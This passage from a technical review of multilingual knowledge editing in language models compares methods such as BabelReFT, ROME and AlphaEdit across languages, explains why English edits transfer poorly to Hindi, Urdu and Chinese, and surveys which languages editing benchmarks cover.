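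The advantage is clear in the first four languages. In Croatian and Russian, chance alone could produce preferences of this size. The speakers also had to choose one version even if both were wrong, so the percentages don't show how many translations were correct. All six languages are European and belong to class 4 or 5. Nobody reported checking the Georgian, Burmese or Quechua questions that the experiments rely on.

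Markers can also worsen the translation of the rest of a sentence. *Just Use XML* (Thennal D K, Biemann and Hatzel, 2026) tested a version of EasyProject, the marker method that Green and colleagues adopted, built on NLLB. Across 203 languages, marking one span lowered the BLEU score from 17.4 to 16.8, and about 14% of the marked spans were missing from the translations. With more complex markings, the score fell to 14.9. Thennal D K and colleagues then trained a translator on text with XML tags, which name each span instead of just bracketing it. With this translator, marking one span did not lower the score, which was 17.6, but complex markings lowered it to 15.5. BabelEdits used similar tags with Google Translate, so its loss may be different.

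### BabelReFT: one module per subject

BabelReFT leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores each edit in a small add-on module. LU-LAFNs does the same and also looks for the subject's name in the question, but BabelReFT needs the new fact in only one language. For example, an edit written in English could change the language that Leonardo DiCaprio speaks to Japanese.

1. List the subject's names. Collect every name for DiCaprio in English and the test languages, from BabelNet and from the marked translations. The Georgian list would include ლეონარდო დიკაპრიო.
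2. Train a module. Give the model the English question and adjust only the module until the model answers "Japanese".
3. Search each new question for the listed names. The search looks for exact strings and handles all the names at once.
4. If a name appears, apply the module to the tokens of that name in one layer of the network. Otherwise, run the model unchanged.

The module changes the vector h of each of these tokens as follows:

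h becomes h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b − W₂h)

Multiplying h by W₂ gives a short list of numbers, 64 in the experiments. W₁h + b gives the learned replacement values. W₂ᵀ converts the difference between the two lists into a full-length vector, which is added to h. W₁, W₂ and b are trained separately for each subject, so an edit about DiCaprio can't overwrite an edit about someone else.

Green and colleagues estimate that modules for 10,000 subjects in a 70-billion-parameter model would take up about 1.3 gigabytes, but this assumes lists of only four numbers. With lists of 64 numbers, as in their experiments, the modules would need about 21 gigabytes.

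This works in a language only if two conditions hold. First, someone has to supply the subject's name as people write it, including any inflected forms. BabelNet covers 600 languages, but it fills some of its gaps in low-resource languages with automatic translation and has few alternative names for subjects in those languages. In the test set, 97% of subjects have only one name in Quechua, while 74% have at least two in Japanese. Second, the model must be able to write the new answer in the test language once the module is active, and a list of names doesn't help with that.

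Exact matching can also switch a module on by mistake. An edit about Jordan, the country, could affect a question about Michael Jordan.

### Results in Georgian, Burmese and Quechua

The 11 test languages were English, Arabic, German, French, Croatian, Italian, Japanese, Georgian, Burmese, Quechua and Chinese. Green and colleagues chose them before the experiments for variety in script, language family and amount of available text. They edited Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B up to 1,042 times in a row, always in English. They compared BabelReFT with four other methods.

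FT-M and FT-L are forms of fine-tuning that change part of one layer, and r-ROME is a version of ROME designed to do less damage. GRACE stores the model's internal state for each edited question. If a later question produces a similar enough state, GRACE replaces part of the model's output with a stored vector.

Reliability here is not the share of right answers. If p is the probability of the new answer before the edit and p′ its probability afterwards,

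score = (p′ − p) / (1 − p)

A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 therefore gives a score of 0.5, which appears as 50 in the table below. The table shows Llama's results after all 1,042 edits.

| Test language | Class | FT-M | GRACE | BabelReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 63.77 | 99.08 | 98.49 |
| Italian | 4 | 33.78 | 0.75 | 64.38 |
| German | 5 | 30.52 | 1.13 | 63.04 |
| French | 5 | 25.87 | 0.38 | 49.86 |
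| Croatian | 4 | 19.86 | 0.47 | 40.92 |
| Arabic | 5 | 7.82 | 0.00 | 20.90 |
| Japanese | 5 | 8.42 | 0.00 | 19.44 |
| Georgian | 3 | 4.83 | 0.00 | 18.38 |
| Chinese | 5 | 11.42 | 0.00 | 13.19 |
| Quechua | 1 | 7.96 | 0.00 | 10.81 |
| Burmese | 1 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 2.17 |

BabelReFT does best in every language but English, where GRACE is slightly ahead. The paper's headline average of 36.5 includes English and falls to 30.3 without it. FT-L averages 1.5 across the 11 languages, and r-ROME scores zero even in English.

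The four European languages other than English all score above 40, and none of the rest scores much above 20. Georgian scores higher than Chinese, which has far more text, so the amount of text doesn't predict the order among languages in non-Latin scripts. Unlike the other low-scoring languages, Quechua uses the Latin alphabet, so many names probably resemble ones in the model's training data, yet it scores only 10.8. A likely reason is that Llama was trained on too little Quechua.

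Llama has some ability in Burmese. Before any edit, it answered 44% of the Burmese questions correctly in Belebele, a reading test with four choices per question, but choosing an answer is much easier than writing one. The editing score may also put Burmese at a disadvantage, because its formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Models usually split Burmese words into many more tokens than English ones, and if a model gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.12.

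Gemma's results might have shown whether editing works better when a model knows more Burmese, since Gemma scored 64% on the same reading test. But the paper's Gemma table has the same per-language scores for BabelReFT as its Llama table. Only the average is usable, and at 40.7 it is slightly higher than Llama's.

The test also somewhat favored BabelReFT, because its lists of names included the spellings from the marked translations that the test questions came from. On MzsRE, where Green and colleagues took the names only from BabelNet, reliability was 44.3 in German and 5.2 in Chinese, compared with 63.0 and 13.2 on BabelEdits. The two benchmarks also use different facts, so missing names may not explain the whole gap.

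Using only English names instead of the multilingual lists lowered average reliability on ordinary questions from 36.5 to 32.1. This drop is smaller than expected from the design, presumably because many names look the same in English, Italian and Croatian. On questions that use an alternative name, the score fell much further, from 27.9 to 12.0. Even with the full lists, scores on these questions were only 3.5 in Japanese and 2.1 in Chinese. In Quechua, at most 28 subjects have an alternative name, so its score of 12.2 means little.

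BabelReFT also scores poorly on questions that require a further step, averaging 1.3 with Llama and 1.6 with Gemma. The other methods scored at or near zero.

### Edits in languages other than English

In a second experiment, Green and colleagues made each edit on its own, in each of the 11 languages in turn. The scores below are BabelReFT's reliability with Llama, averaged over all 11 test languages.

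| Edit language | Average reliability |
|---|---|
| German | 43.65 |
| Italian | 41.54 |
| Croatian | 39.18 |
| French | 39.02 |
| English | 37.48 |
| Quechua | 29.01 |
| Chinese | 27.64 |
| Arabic | 27.02 |
| Japanese | 24.46 |
| Georgian | 22.10 |
| Burmese | 9.41 |

English ranks fifth, although most studies treat it as the natural choice for edits. On Gemma it comes second to German. These averages favour European languages, which make up five of the 11, but this advantage applies equally to English edits.

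The Quechua result is more surprising. Quechua edits scored 29 overall, so even if they worked perfectly in Quechua, they must have averaged about 22 in the other ten languages. Edits therefore seem to transfer out of Quechua more easily than into it. Swahili edits also did well with English questions in CroLin-MQuAKE, and both languages use the Latin alphabet. Burmese edits seem to transfer little, since a perfect score in Burmese alone would account for 9.1 of their 9.4 points.

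### Damage to other abilities

An edited model can give the new answer but fail at other tasks. Green and colleagues checked for this with Belebele and XQuAD, a test in which the model reads a passage and writes its own answer. Of the test languages, Belebele covers all but Quechua, and XQuAD covers only Arabic, German, English and Chinese. The table gives averages after 1,042 English edits.

| Method | Llama, Belebele | Llama, XQuAD | Gemma, Belebele | Gemma, XQuAD |
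|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 73.59 | 29.60 | 84.68 | 31.79 |
| FT-L | 72.92 | 19.35 | 84.64 | 26.37 |
| FT-M | 60.26 | 0.36 | 84.40 | 29.81 |
| r-ROME | 22.58 | 0.00 | 28.62 | 4.33 |
| GRACE | 73.50 | 29.71 | 84.71 | 31.76 |
| BabelReFT | 73.39 | 29.18 | 84.70 | 31.70 |

BabelReFT and GRACE do almost no harm because they rarely act on text unrelated to an edit. With r-ROME, Llama's XQuAD score was already zero after 100 edits.

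The choice of test makes a large difference. After 500 edits with FT-M, Llama still scored 68.1 on Belebele, where it only had to pick a letter, but scored 1.6 on XQuAD, where it had to write an answer. Green and colleagues therefore recommend tests in which the model writes freely.

FT-M damaged Gemma far less than Llama, but it also edited Gemma less successfully, with an average reliability of 9.8 against 19.5. The training steps were five times larger for Llama. Green and colleagues chose such settings purely for editing success, so gentler settings might have given fine-tuning a better balance between successful edits and damage.

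All these edits were in English. Sun and colleagues, who developed LangEdit, measured the effect of editing in several languages (*Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*). After 1,600 edits with MEMIT in English and Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 73.4 on four other tasks, almost the same as before editing. After 2,400 edits in six languages, it averaged 4.6. The second run had more edits as well as more languages, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from each.

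A comparison using AlphaEdit on Llama3-8B comes closer to isolating the effect of language. The model edited in all six languages scored 3 to 15 points lower on the other tasks than models edited in just one, depending on the language. However, AlphaEdit didn't lower the overall average on Qwen2.5-7B, so the damage also depends on the model.

### One edit that disables other languages

A single edit can disable a model. In their single-edit experiment, Green and colleagues measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. With FT-M, an edit to Llama in English raised perplexity by an average of 3.4 across the test languages, while an edit in German raised it by 40 and one in Quechua by 577. A few disastrous edits can dominate such averages, but edits in Quechua also did the most harm with FT-L and r-ROME. The risk may therefore be greatest in the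 languages that most need corrections.

GRACE, which was harmless in the long series of edits, raised perplexity by more than 50,000 on average. With only one stored edit, its settings let it act on almost any input. BabelReFT barely raised perplexity.

Green and colleagues then picked some of the most destructive FT-M edits and ran XQuAD on the edited models. Each row below the first shows the effect of one edit on Llama.

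| Edit language | Arabic | German | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 28 | 34 | 32 | 22 |
| Japanese | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Italian | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| French | 4 | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| German | 7 | 4 | 28 | 4 |

These are worst cases, and the paper gives no estimate of how common they are. The Japanese edit left the model almost unable to answer in any of the four languages. The German edit ruined the answers in German, Arabic and Chinese but lowered the English score by only four points, so a developer who checked the edited model only in English would probably not have noticed a problem.

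## Why an edit made in English often fails in Hindi, Urdu or Chinese

Edits made to a model's weights in English have mostly failed in Chinese, Tamil and other languages distant from English, across test sets. The usual explanation is language anisotropy, which means that a model tends to represent the same content in different internal directions for different languages. Xu and colleagues brought the idea into model editing in 2022 with LiME. Durrani and colleagues list anisotropy among the field's open problems and add that researchers know little about whether the circuits that recall a fact align across languages.

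For several years, the term "anisotropy" named the failure but did little to explain it. *CLM-Bench* found that English and Chinese edits are nearly orthogonal, but did not show how this would stop an edit from transferring. Verma and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi later explained it for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. These methods compute their weight changes with explicit formulas, so it is possible to calculate how much of an English edit carries over to a Hindi question.

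### What the English edits did

Verma and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B in English, then tested them in English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. They used the translated zsRE and CounterFact questions from BMIKE-53. The table shows Llama's results on CounterFact. The percentages show how often the new answer was more probable than the old one after the edit. The other columns show how much the edit typically multiplied the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old one's; these figures are converted from the paper's logarithms.

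| Test language | ROME, new answer likelier | ROME, ratio multiplied by | AlphaEdit, new answer likelier | AlphaEdit, ratio multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.78 | 1.3 | 96.99 | 2,600 |
| German | 72.62 | 1.5 | 89.61 | 100 |
| Hindi | 49.61 | 0.98 | 58.74 | 1.3 |
| Urdu | 46.70 | 0.97 | 54.08 | 1.2 |
| Chinese | 33.59 | 0.82 | 57.86 | 1.2 |

With AlphaEdit, English edits had a large effect in German and almost none in the other three languages. The paper gives no scores for the unedited model, but the ratios hardly moved, so the model probably scored nearly as high in Hindi before the edit as it did afterwards (58.74%, which could be mistaken for partial success).

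ROME barely worked even in English, so its scores are a poor test of whether edits transfer between languages. It did better on zsRE, where the new answer was more likely in 76.12% of cases in English, 82.77% in German and 51.29% in Chinese. MEMIT scored only 5.15% in English on CounterFact, so there was little to transfer.

Editing Llama directly in Hindi or Urdu can change its answers in that language. ROME's Hindi edits doubled the ratio in Hindi, and its Urdu edits tripled it in Urdu. AlphaEdit's Hindi edits multiplied the ratio in Hindi by only 2.3. AlphaEdit therefore works far less well in Hindi whatever the edit language, and poor transfer does not explain most of its drop from 2,600 in English to 1.3 in Hindi.

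### A Hindi question produces a different key

As the ROME formula showed, an English edit reaches a question in another language only in part. If k₁ is the English key, k₂ the other question's key and r₁ the change to the English output, the other question receives αr₁, where

α = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

Suppose keys had two entries instead of the 14,336 they have in Llama, and let C be the identity matrix, so that it drops out. Let the English key be (1, 0), the German key (0.21, 0.98) and the Hindi key (0.03, 1.00), all with a length of about 1. The edit adds r₁k₁ᵀ to the weights. Multiplying this term by a key gives r₁ times the key's first entry, so the second entry, which makes up nearly all of the Hindi key, has no effect. The edit therefore adds r₁ to the output for the English question, 0.21r₁ for the German one and 0.03r₁ for the Hindi one.

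The first entries in this example are the averages that Verma and colleagues measured in layer 20 of Llama, where they made the ROME edits. The average was about 0.02 for Urdu and 0.09 for Chinese. Choosing another layer would help in German, where α peaks at about 0.4 near layer 12, but α stays below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. The languages rank similarly in Gemma, but the values are generally lower.

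It is surprising that edits made in English transfer better to Chinese than to Hindi or Urdu, because Hindi and Urdu are related to English and Chinese is not. Verma and colleagues suggest that word order matters more than ancestry, since English and Chinese usually put the verb before the object, while Hindi and Urdu usually put it at the end. But Chinese also has far more digital text than Hindi or Urdu, which would explain the result equally well, and four languages are too few to decide between the two explanations.

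Chinese has a higher α than Hindi or Urdu but the lowest ROME score of the three, so the language with the lowest α is not always the one that does worst.

Editing many facts at once adds another problem. Verma and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 50 facts at a time, then compared the combined strength with which the 49 unrelated edits reached a question to the strength of the relevant edit. The ratio was 4 to 5 in German and 8 to 20 in Hindi and Urdu. If all 50 edits reached a question equally, the ratio would be 7, the square root of 49, so in Hindi and Urdu a typical unrelated edit reaches the question more strongly than the relevant one.

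### The change Hindi needs points elsewhere

Even if α were 1, the edit could still fail, because r₁ is the change that makes the model write the answer in English. To find out what Hindi needs, Verma and colleagues had ROME compute an edit from the Hindi question and its Hindi answer. This gave a second change, r₂, which they split into two parts:

r₂ = γr₁ + r₂⊥

The first part points along the English change, and γ is its size relative to r₁. The other part, r₂⊥, is at right angles to r₁, so no multiple of the English change can supply any of it. The English edit delivers αr₁ where Hindi needs r₂, and the squared length of what is missing, relative to that of r₁, is

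‖r₂ − αr₁‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r₂⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

The first term is the shortfall along the English direction. The second is the sideways part, which stays the same whatever α is.

For Hindi in layer 20, the averages are 0.231 for γ, 0.025 for α and 0.901 for the relative length of the sideways part. Putting them into the formula gives

(0.231 − 0.025)² + 0.901² ≈ 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85

With no edit, α would be 0 and the result 0.87, so the English edit closes hardly any of the gap. Even a perfectly matched α of 0.231 would leave 0.81. This is only an illustration, because squaring averages is not the same as averaging the squared values for individual facts.

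Verma and colleagues tested whether the sideways part was large only because they had edited the wrong layer. For each of 82 facts, they chose whichever of seven layers made the sideways part smallest. This isn't possible in practice because it requires knowing the Hindi answer. The average for Hindi fell from 0.895 to 0.801, and the averages for the other languages were still between 0.77 and 0.80. The sideways part was also no smaller for longer answers, at least up to 16 tokens.

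One check compared translations of a fact with other English versions of it. One version reworded the sentence, and another reversed it, changing "The capital of X is Y" to "Y is the capital of X". The results are averages over 21 facts.

| Version of the fact | γ | Sideways part |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 0.556 | 0.718 |
| English, reversed | 0.522 | 0.829 |
| German | 0.591 | 0.826 |
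| Urdu | 0.190 | 0.920 |
| Hindi | 0.229 | 0.941 |
| Chinese | 0.400 | 1.031 |

*CLM-Bench* did not make this comparison with other English wordings. Most of the sideways part is present within English. German looks much like reversed English. Switching to Hindi, Urdu or Chinese adds about 0.25 on average to the value for an English rewording.

A large component perpendicular to the English direction also can't be enough on its own to make an edit fail. In the Bi-ZsRE experiments, ROME's English edits worked on 88% of reworded English questions in one model, even though the changes for two wordings probably differed there too. Hindi and Urdu may stand out more because little of the English edit reaches them and little of the change they need lies in the English direction.

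### What English alone cannot correct

An editor could try to adjust the English change before applying it, for example with a rule that converts r₁ into something closer to r₂. Verma and colleagues show that the success of any such rule, f, depends on how well the English change predicts the one that Hindi needs:

average of ‖r₂ − αf(r₁)‖² ≥ η · Var(r₂)

Var(r₂) measures how much the necessary changes vary from fact to fact, and η is the share of this variation that nobody could predict from r₁ and α. If η is close to 1, no rule based on r₁ and α can do much better than applying the average Hindi change to every fact.

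They estimated η for r₁ alone with a linear predictor, a small neural network and a predictor that averages the most similar known cases. The best of the three explained only 3.6% of the variation in German, 2.8% in Chinese, 1.2% in Hindi and 0.8% in Urdu. A better predictor might explain more, so the true η may be lower than these estimates. Some of the unpredictability may also come from ROME's search for each change, since even two English wordings lead to quite different changes.

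The limit applies only to rules that use the English change alone. It does not apply to corrections that also use the Hindi key, the wording of the question or the identity of the language. Prompt-based methods such as IKE and ReMaKE are also outside its scope, as are LU-LAFNs when the editor supplies the answer in every language.

### Training the languages to line up

Verma and colleagues also tried to make the model's internal states more similar across languages before editing. They fine-tuned layers 16 to 25 on up to 2,000 zsRE facts in parallel translation. This training aimed to make the states for the same subject in two languages more similar to each other than to the states for other subjects. They also trained the model to predict Wikipedia text to preserve its general abilities.

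In Hindi, α rose from 0.025 to 0.618, γ rose slightly to 0.261, and the sideways part grew to 0.952. The same illustration now gives

(0.261 − 0.618)² + 0.952² ≈ 0.13 + 0.91 ≈ 1.03

The gap did not shrink, although α is now about 25 times as large. The English edit moves the output too far in its own direction (0.618, where Hindi needs 0.261) and still adds none of the sideways change that Hindi needs. By this calculation, the aligned model would be closer to the right Hindi output with no edit, which would leave a gap of 0.97.

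The next table gives the values before and after alignment for ROME on Llama, with the gaps calculated from averages in the same way.

| Test language | α | Squared gap | New answer likelier | Ratio multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 → 0.86 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 72.6 → 61.2 | 1.5 → 3.3 |
| Hindi | 0.03 → 0.62 | 0.85 → 1.03 | 49.6 → 50.2 | 0.98 → 1.00 |
| Urdu | 0.02 → 0.52 | 0.81 → 0.97 | 46.7 → 59.2 | 0.97 → 1.06 |
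| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 33.6 → 39.5 | 0.82 → 0.86 |

Measured by the ratio in the last column, alignment made English edits more effective in English and German and made little difference elsewhere, which fits the view that raising α is not enough. The percentages rose in Urdu and Chinese, but an English edit in the aligned model still changes the Urdu ratio by only 6%, too little to account for Urdu's gain of 12 points. The training itself probably changed which answers Llama ranked higher before any edit. In German, the percentage fell even though the effect of an edit more than doubled.

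Other combinations gave mixed results. With AlphaEdit on the same layers of Llama, the share of cases in which the new answer was more likely fell by about six percentage points in each of Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. On Gemma, ROME did worse after alignment in 14 of 15 comparisons, while MEMIT improved in most.

The training also damaged the models. Llama's accuracy on XNLI fell by 4 to 8 points in every language. It fell the most in Urdu, from 45% to 37%, when guessing would score 33%. Longer training did more damage, and by the fifth pass through the data, Gemma's perplexity on Urdu text had risen from about 15 to nearly 300.

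### How much of the failure the gap explains

The decomposition is exact, but it describes the output of one layer, not the model's answer. To link the two, Verma and colleagues measured how much more an edit in the test language improved the probability of the right answer than an English edit did. This difference tended to be larger for facts with a larger gap, but the correlations were only 0.22 in German, 0.20 in Urdu, 0.12 in Hindi and 0.11 in Chinese. Squaring the highest gives about 0.05, so the size of the gap explains very little of why some edits transfer and others do not. These weak correlations are consistent with the mathematics. To a first approximation, a small gap guarantees a small difference in performance, but a large gap may lie in a direction that hardly affects the answer.

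ROME's weakness in English is another reason for caution. If r₁ barely makes Llama prefer the new answer in English, its direction may be weak evidence of how the model would express that fact after a successful edit.

AlphaEdit on Gemma does not fit the account. Its English edits to CounterFact facts multiplied the ratio by several thousand in Hindi, far more than its Hindi edits did, yet on zsRE its English edits failed even in English. Even on Llama, AlphaEdit gave an odd result in Urdu, where edits made in Hindi, Chinese and Urdu all roughly doubled the ratio. It is doubtful that the Hindi edits worked because Hindi is closely related to Urdu, since the Chinese edits had an equal effect.

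The study covers five languages, two models of at most 8 billion parameters, and three closely related methods. It can explain why ROME edits have so little effect in Hindi, but not why edits made by fine-tuning or a hypernetwork such as MEND also transfer poorly.

### The parts of recall that languages share

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) found that important steps of recall work across languages, so poor transfer does not mean that a model stores every fact separately for each language. The study covered three multilingual models, XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, and copied an internal vector from an English run into a run in another language.

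Fierro and colleagues took the vector at the last token of an English prompt, such as "France's capital is", and put it in the same place in the model's run on a Spanish prompt, such as "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"). When they did this at certain layers, the models often completed the Spanish prompt correctly but in English, with "Berlin" rather than "Berlín". The copied vector therefore carried the output language but not yet the answer, and it worked with a subject that the model had read in Spanish.

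Copying the vector from "France's capital is" into "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is") at middle layers often led XGLM and EuroLLM to give answers such as "París". The answer was now a capital instead of a language, but it was still in Spanish. These two models therefore seem to determine the requested property before the language of the answer. In mT5, both happen at about the same stage.

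Fierro and colleagues conclude that models represent a fact's subject and property in largely the same way across languages but produce the answer in a language-specific step. Two other studies describe a similar division. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports shared representations inside the model and language-specific processing in the late layers. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) proposes that models recall facts through a mechanism centred on English and then convert the answer into the target language. Its dataset has 2,862 facts in six languages, including Chinese.

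If models share their representation of subjects, we might expect English and Hindi keys to be more alike than an α of 0.025 suggests. The studies differ in models and languages. Fierro and colleagues tested Russian, Arabic, Turkish and Vietnamese, among others, but not German, Hindi, Urdu or Chinese, and they did not test any Llama models. They also used only facts that the model already answered correctly, which favours languages it knows well.

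α may also understate how much the languages share. To protect other facts, ROME uses C⁻¹ to give little weight to the directions that ordinary text uses most. Two keys could be similar in those directions and still have a very low α.

The language-specific last step fits the evidence on r₂ better. ROME searches for a change that makes the model write a particular answer, so the change for a Hindi answer should include some of what makes the model write in Hindi. Fierro and colleagues recommend that editing methods also target the later MLPs, which help produce the answer. Moving ROME from layer 20 to layer 24 of Llama did not make English edits work in Hindi, but this did not fully test the idea because ROME still took its key from the subject's name. Fierro and colleagues found information about the answer's language at the last token of the question.

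## Which languages have been studied and which have not

Verma and colleagues studied four other languages to explain why English edits fail. Researchers have written test questions in at least 69 languages, including English. They have published separate scores for 58 of these, made edits in 30, and had speakers check some of the material in 17. Only three have a test set about facts from their own culture.

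### Five degrees of coverage

All but one of the 69 languages come from two lists. Nie and colleagues list 53 languages for BMIKE-53, and Green and colleagues list 60 for BabelEdits, with 45 on both lists. The remaining language is Kannada, which *Breaking Boundaries* tested.

A place on a list can mean very little, so it helps to separate five degrees of coverage:

1. Items: a test set has material in the language.
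2. Results: someone has published a separate score for the language.
3. Edits: someone has given a model new facts in the language and reported the effect.
4. Checks: speakers have looked over at least some of the items.
5. Own facts: a test set draws on the language's own culture instead of translating facts chosen elsewhere.

The table puts each language in the row for the highest degree it has reached. The number after each language is its class in the grading by Joshi and colleagues.

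| Highest degree | Latin script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Own facts | English 5 | Arabic 5, Chinese 5 |
| Checks | Catalan 4, Croatian 4, French 5, German 5, Italian 4, Spanish 5 | Bengali 3, Bulgarian 3 (Cyrillic), Gujarati 1, Hebrew 3, Hindi 4 (Devanagari), Japanese 5, Russian 4 (Cyrillic), Ukrainian 3 (Cyrillic) |
| Edits | Czech 4, Dutch 4, Portuguese 4, Quechua 1, Swahili 2, Turkish 4, Vietnamese 4 | Burmese 1, Georgian 3, Kannada, Tamil 3, Thai 3, Urdu 3 (Arabic) |
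| Results | Afrikaans 3, Albanian, Azerbaijani 1, Basque 4, Cebuano, Danish 3, Estonian 3, Finnish 4, Galician, Hungarian 4, Indonesian 3, Irish, Latin, Latvian, Lithuanian 3, Malay 3, Polish 4, Romanian 3, Slovak 3, Slovenian, Swedish 4, Welsh | Armenian 1, Belarusian 3 (Cyrillic), Greek 3, Korean 4 (Hangul), Persian 4 (Arabic), Serbian 4 (Cyrillic) |
| Items | Haitian Creole 2, Javanese 1, Norwegian 1, Tagalog 3, Uzbek 3, Yoruba 2 | Kazakh 3 (Cyrillic), Malayalam 1, Marathi 2 (Devanagari), Punjabi 2 (Gurmukhi), Telugu 1 |

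The classes come from the appendix to BabelEdits, which does not classify the nine languages outside that set. The appendix's script column contains some errors. For example, it lists Yoruba under Arabic script and Tagalog under a Brahmic one, though both use the Latin alphabet.

Including LiME in the table would move many languages up a row. Xu and colleagues made edits in all 53 languages of mLAMA, which appear to be the same 53 as in BMIKE-53. The table omits these edits because the test accepted names in the language of the edit and the results for each language appear only as points on a chart.

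For most languages in the "Results" row, the only readable score comes from BMIKE-53. BMIKE-53 tests edits made by putting an English fact in the prompt, so there is hardly any evidence about edits to a model's weights for languages such as Indonesian, Swedish or Welsh.

### From English to Quechua

English has reached every degree almost by default. Most test sets start from English questions, and most studies make their edits in English.

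Chinese has been studied through CKnowEdit, which includes idioms and classical poetry, and to a lesser extent through *CLM-Bench*. Arabic belongs in the same group, but the evidence is thinner. Its local facts come from a small dataset by Ali and colleagues, and nobody has shown whether an edit to such a fact carries over from Arabic to another language.

German has about as much digital text as Chinese, and at least ten studies report separate scores for it. A specialist also corrected the German questions in MLaKE. But no test set includes questions about facts known mainly to German speakers, so having plenty of text in a language does not by itself lead to questions about local knowledge.

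Hindi is a similar case, with fewer studies. Researchers have made edits in Hindi in several studies, and native speakers checked 150 translated claims for Beniwal and colleagues' study. All the facts came from datasets compiled without Hindi speakers in mind.

Swahili is less well covered than it looks. None of the following studies shows whether an edited model can state a new fact in Swahili. Si and colleagues only required the edited model to pick one of three labels. Khandelwal and colleagues paired their Swahili edits with English questions, and experts checked samples of their translations in four languages, but not in Swahili. BabelEdits has proper Swahili questions, but Green and colleagues did not run them.

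This is not because Swahili lacks test material. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 242 datasets from 51 multilingual benchmarks of all kinds in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. They name Swahili, Hindi, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic as languages that appear in at least 19 datasets.

BabelEdits, by Green and colleagues, is the only study that covers Burmese or Quechua. It made and tested edits in both languages, which only LiME has done for Korean. But it doesn't report having Burmese or Quechua speakers check the questions, so bad questions could partly explain the near-zero Burmese score.

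### What has no coverage at all

The next table counts the 60 graded languages. The totals in the second column are calculated from the shares that Joshi and colleagues give for each class.

| Class | Languages in the class | Items | Results | Edits | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 28 | 21 | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 220 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
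| 0 | about 2,190 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Test items exist for every language in the top two classes and for three-quarters of class 3. Coverage drops sharply below that, with Swahili the only language with a result in class 2 and Gujarati the only checked language in class 1. In Gujarati, the edited model only had to answer true or false. The nine ungraded languages would add a few to the middle rows but none to class 0, since a translation program could hardly produce questions in a language with virtually no text.

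Editing research covers languages in classes 0 and 1 much less than other multilingual testing does. They make up 65% of the languages in the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues but 15% of those in BabelEdits. Coverage in general multilingual testing is often shallow too, since most languages in classes 0 to 2 have tests for only one to three kinds of task. Many also appear in only one dataset. The audit puts the share at 36%, but its count of 48 out of 219 languages works out to 22%.

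Africa has over 2,000 languages. Apart from European languages, only four with large communities of native speakers there appear in any editing test set: Afrikaans, Swahili, Yoruba and Arabic. A shortage of data cannot fully explain this. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) grades African languages by available text, translation quality, number of speakers and national AI policy, and rates 15 of them "fully ready" for AI safety benchmarks. Editing test sets cover three of these (Afrikaans, Swahili and Yoruba) and omit the other 12, which include Hausa, Amharic, Somali, Zulu and Igbo. A language with enough text and good enough translation for a safety benchmark should have enough for an editing test.

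BMIKE-53 includes Latin, which has no native speakers, but not Hausa, Amharic or Khmer. Hausa has more than 50 million speakers, Amharic has 22 million by the count of Joshi and colleagues, and Khmer has more than 15 million.

Quechua is the only Indigenous language of the Americas on either list; Guarani, Aymara and Nahuatl are missing. Neither list includes any Oceanic language, such as Samoan or Māori, and Uppadhyay and colleagues found none in their 51 benchmarks.

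The 69 languages use about 20 scripts, which do not include Ethiopic, Khmer, Lao, Tibetan, Sinhala or Odia. These gaps matter because results from one non-Latin script do not predict results from another well. In BMIKE-53, the results for Japanese and Georgian differ from each other about as much as either differs from the results for German.

Dialects are almost entirely absent. Both lists have a single entry for Arabic. Yet among African languages, Egyptian Arabic has the most Wikipedia articles and Moroccan Arabic has the most documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text, according to Azime and colleagues.

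The test sets also assume that each language has one standard way of writing. Many people type Hindi or Urdu in Latin letters, and several Turkic languages are written in two alphabets. *TUMLU* (2025), a set of school-subject questions in Turkic languages, has both Cyrillic and Latin versions for Kazakh, Uzbek and Crimean Tatar. Scores differed between the alphabets, and all three models compared did better in Latin on Crimean Tatar. The risk that an edit fails in the other alphabet is greatest with LU-LAFNs and BabelReFT, because they apply an edit only when they find a listed spelling of the subject's name.

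### Studies of single languages

Arabic and Chinese have dedicated editing studies, and one study pairs Catalan with English. Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no comparable studies for Korean, Japanese, Persian, Vietnamese or the Turkic languages, and a general search for African languages found none either. The searches did not include Indonesian, Amharic, Yoruba or Hausa by name. They could also have missed studies that use different terms or appeared outside arXiv.

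The closest work on Vietnamese is *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), a set of 7,995 Vietnamese questions built from the official tables for a reform that changed an unusually large number of facts. The reform, which took effect in July 2025, cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34, abolished districts and reduced the number of wards and communes from 10,035 to 3,321. For instance, an address in Bến Nghé ward in Ho Chi Minh City is now in Sài Gòn ward. About 400 of the addresses omit diacritics, as people often do when typing.

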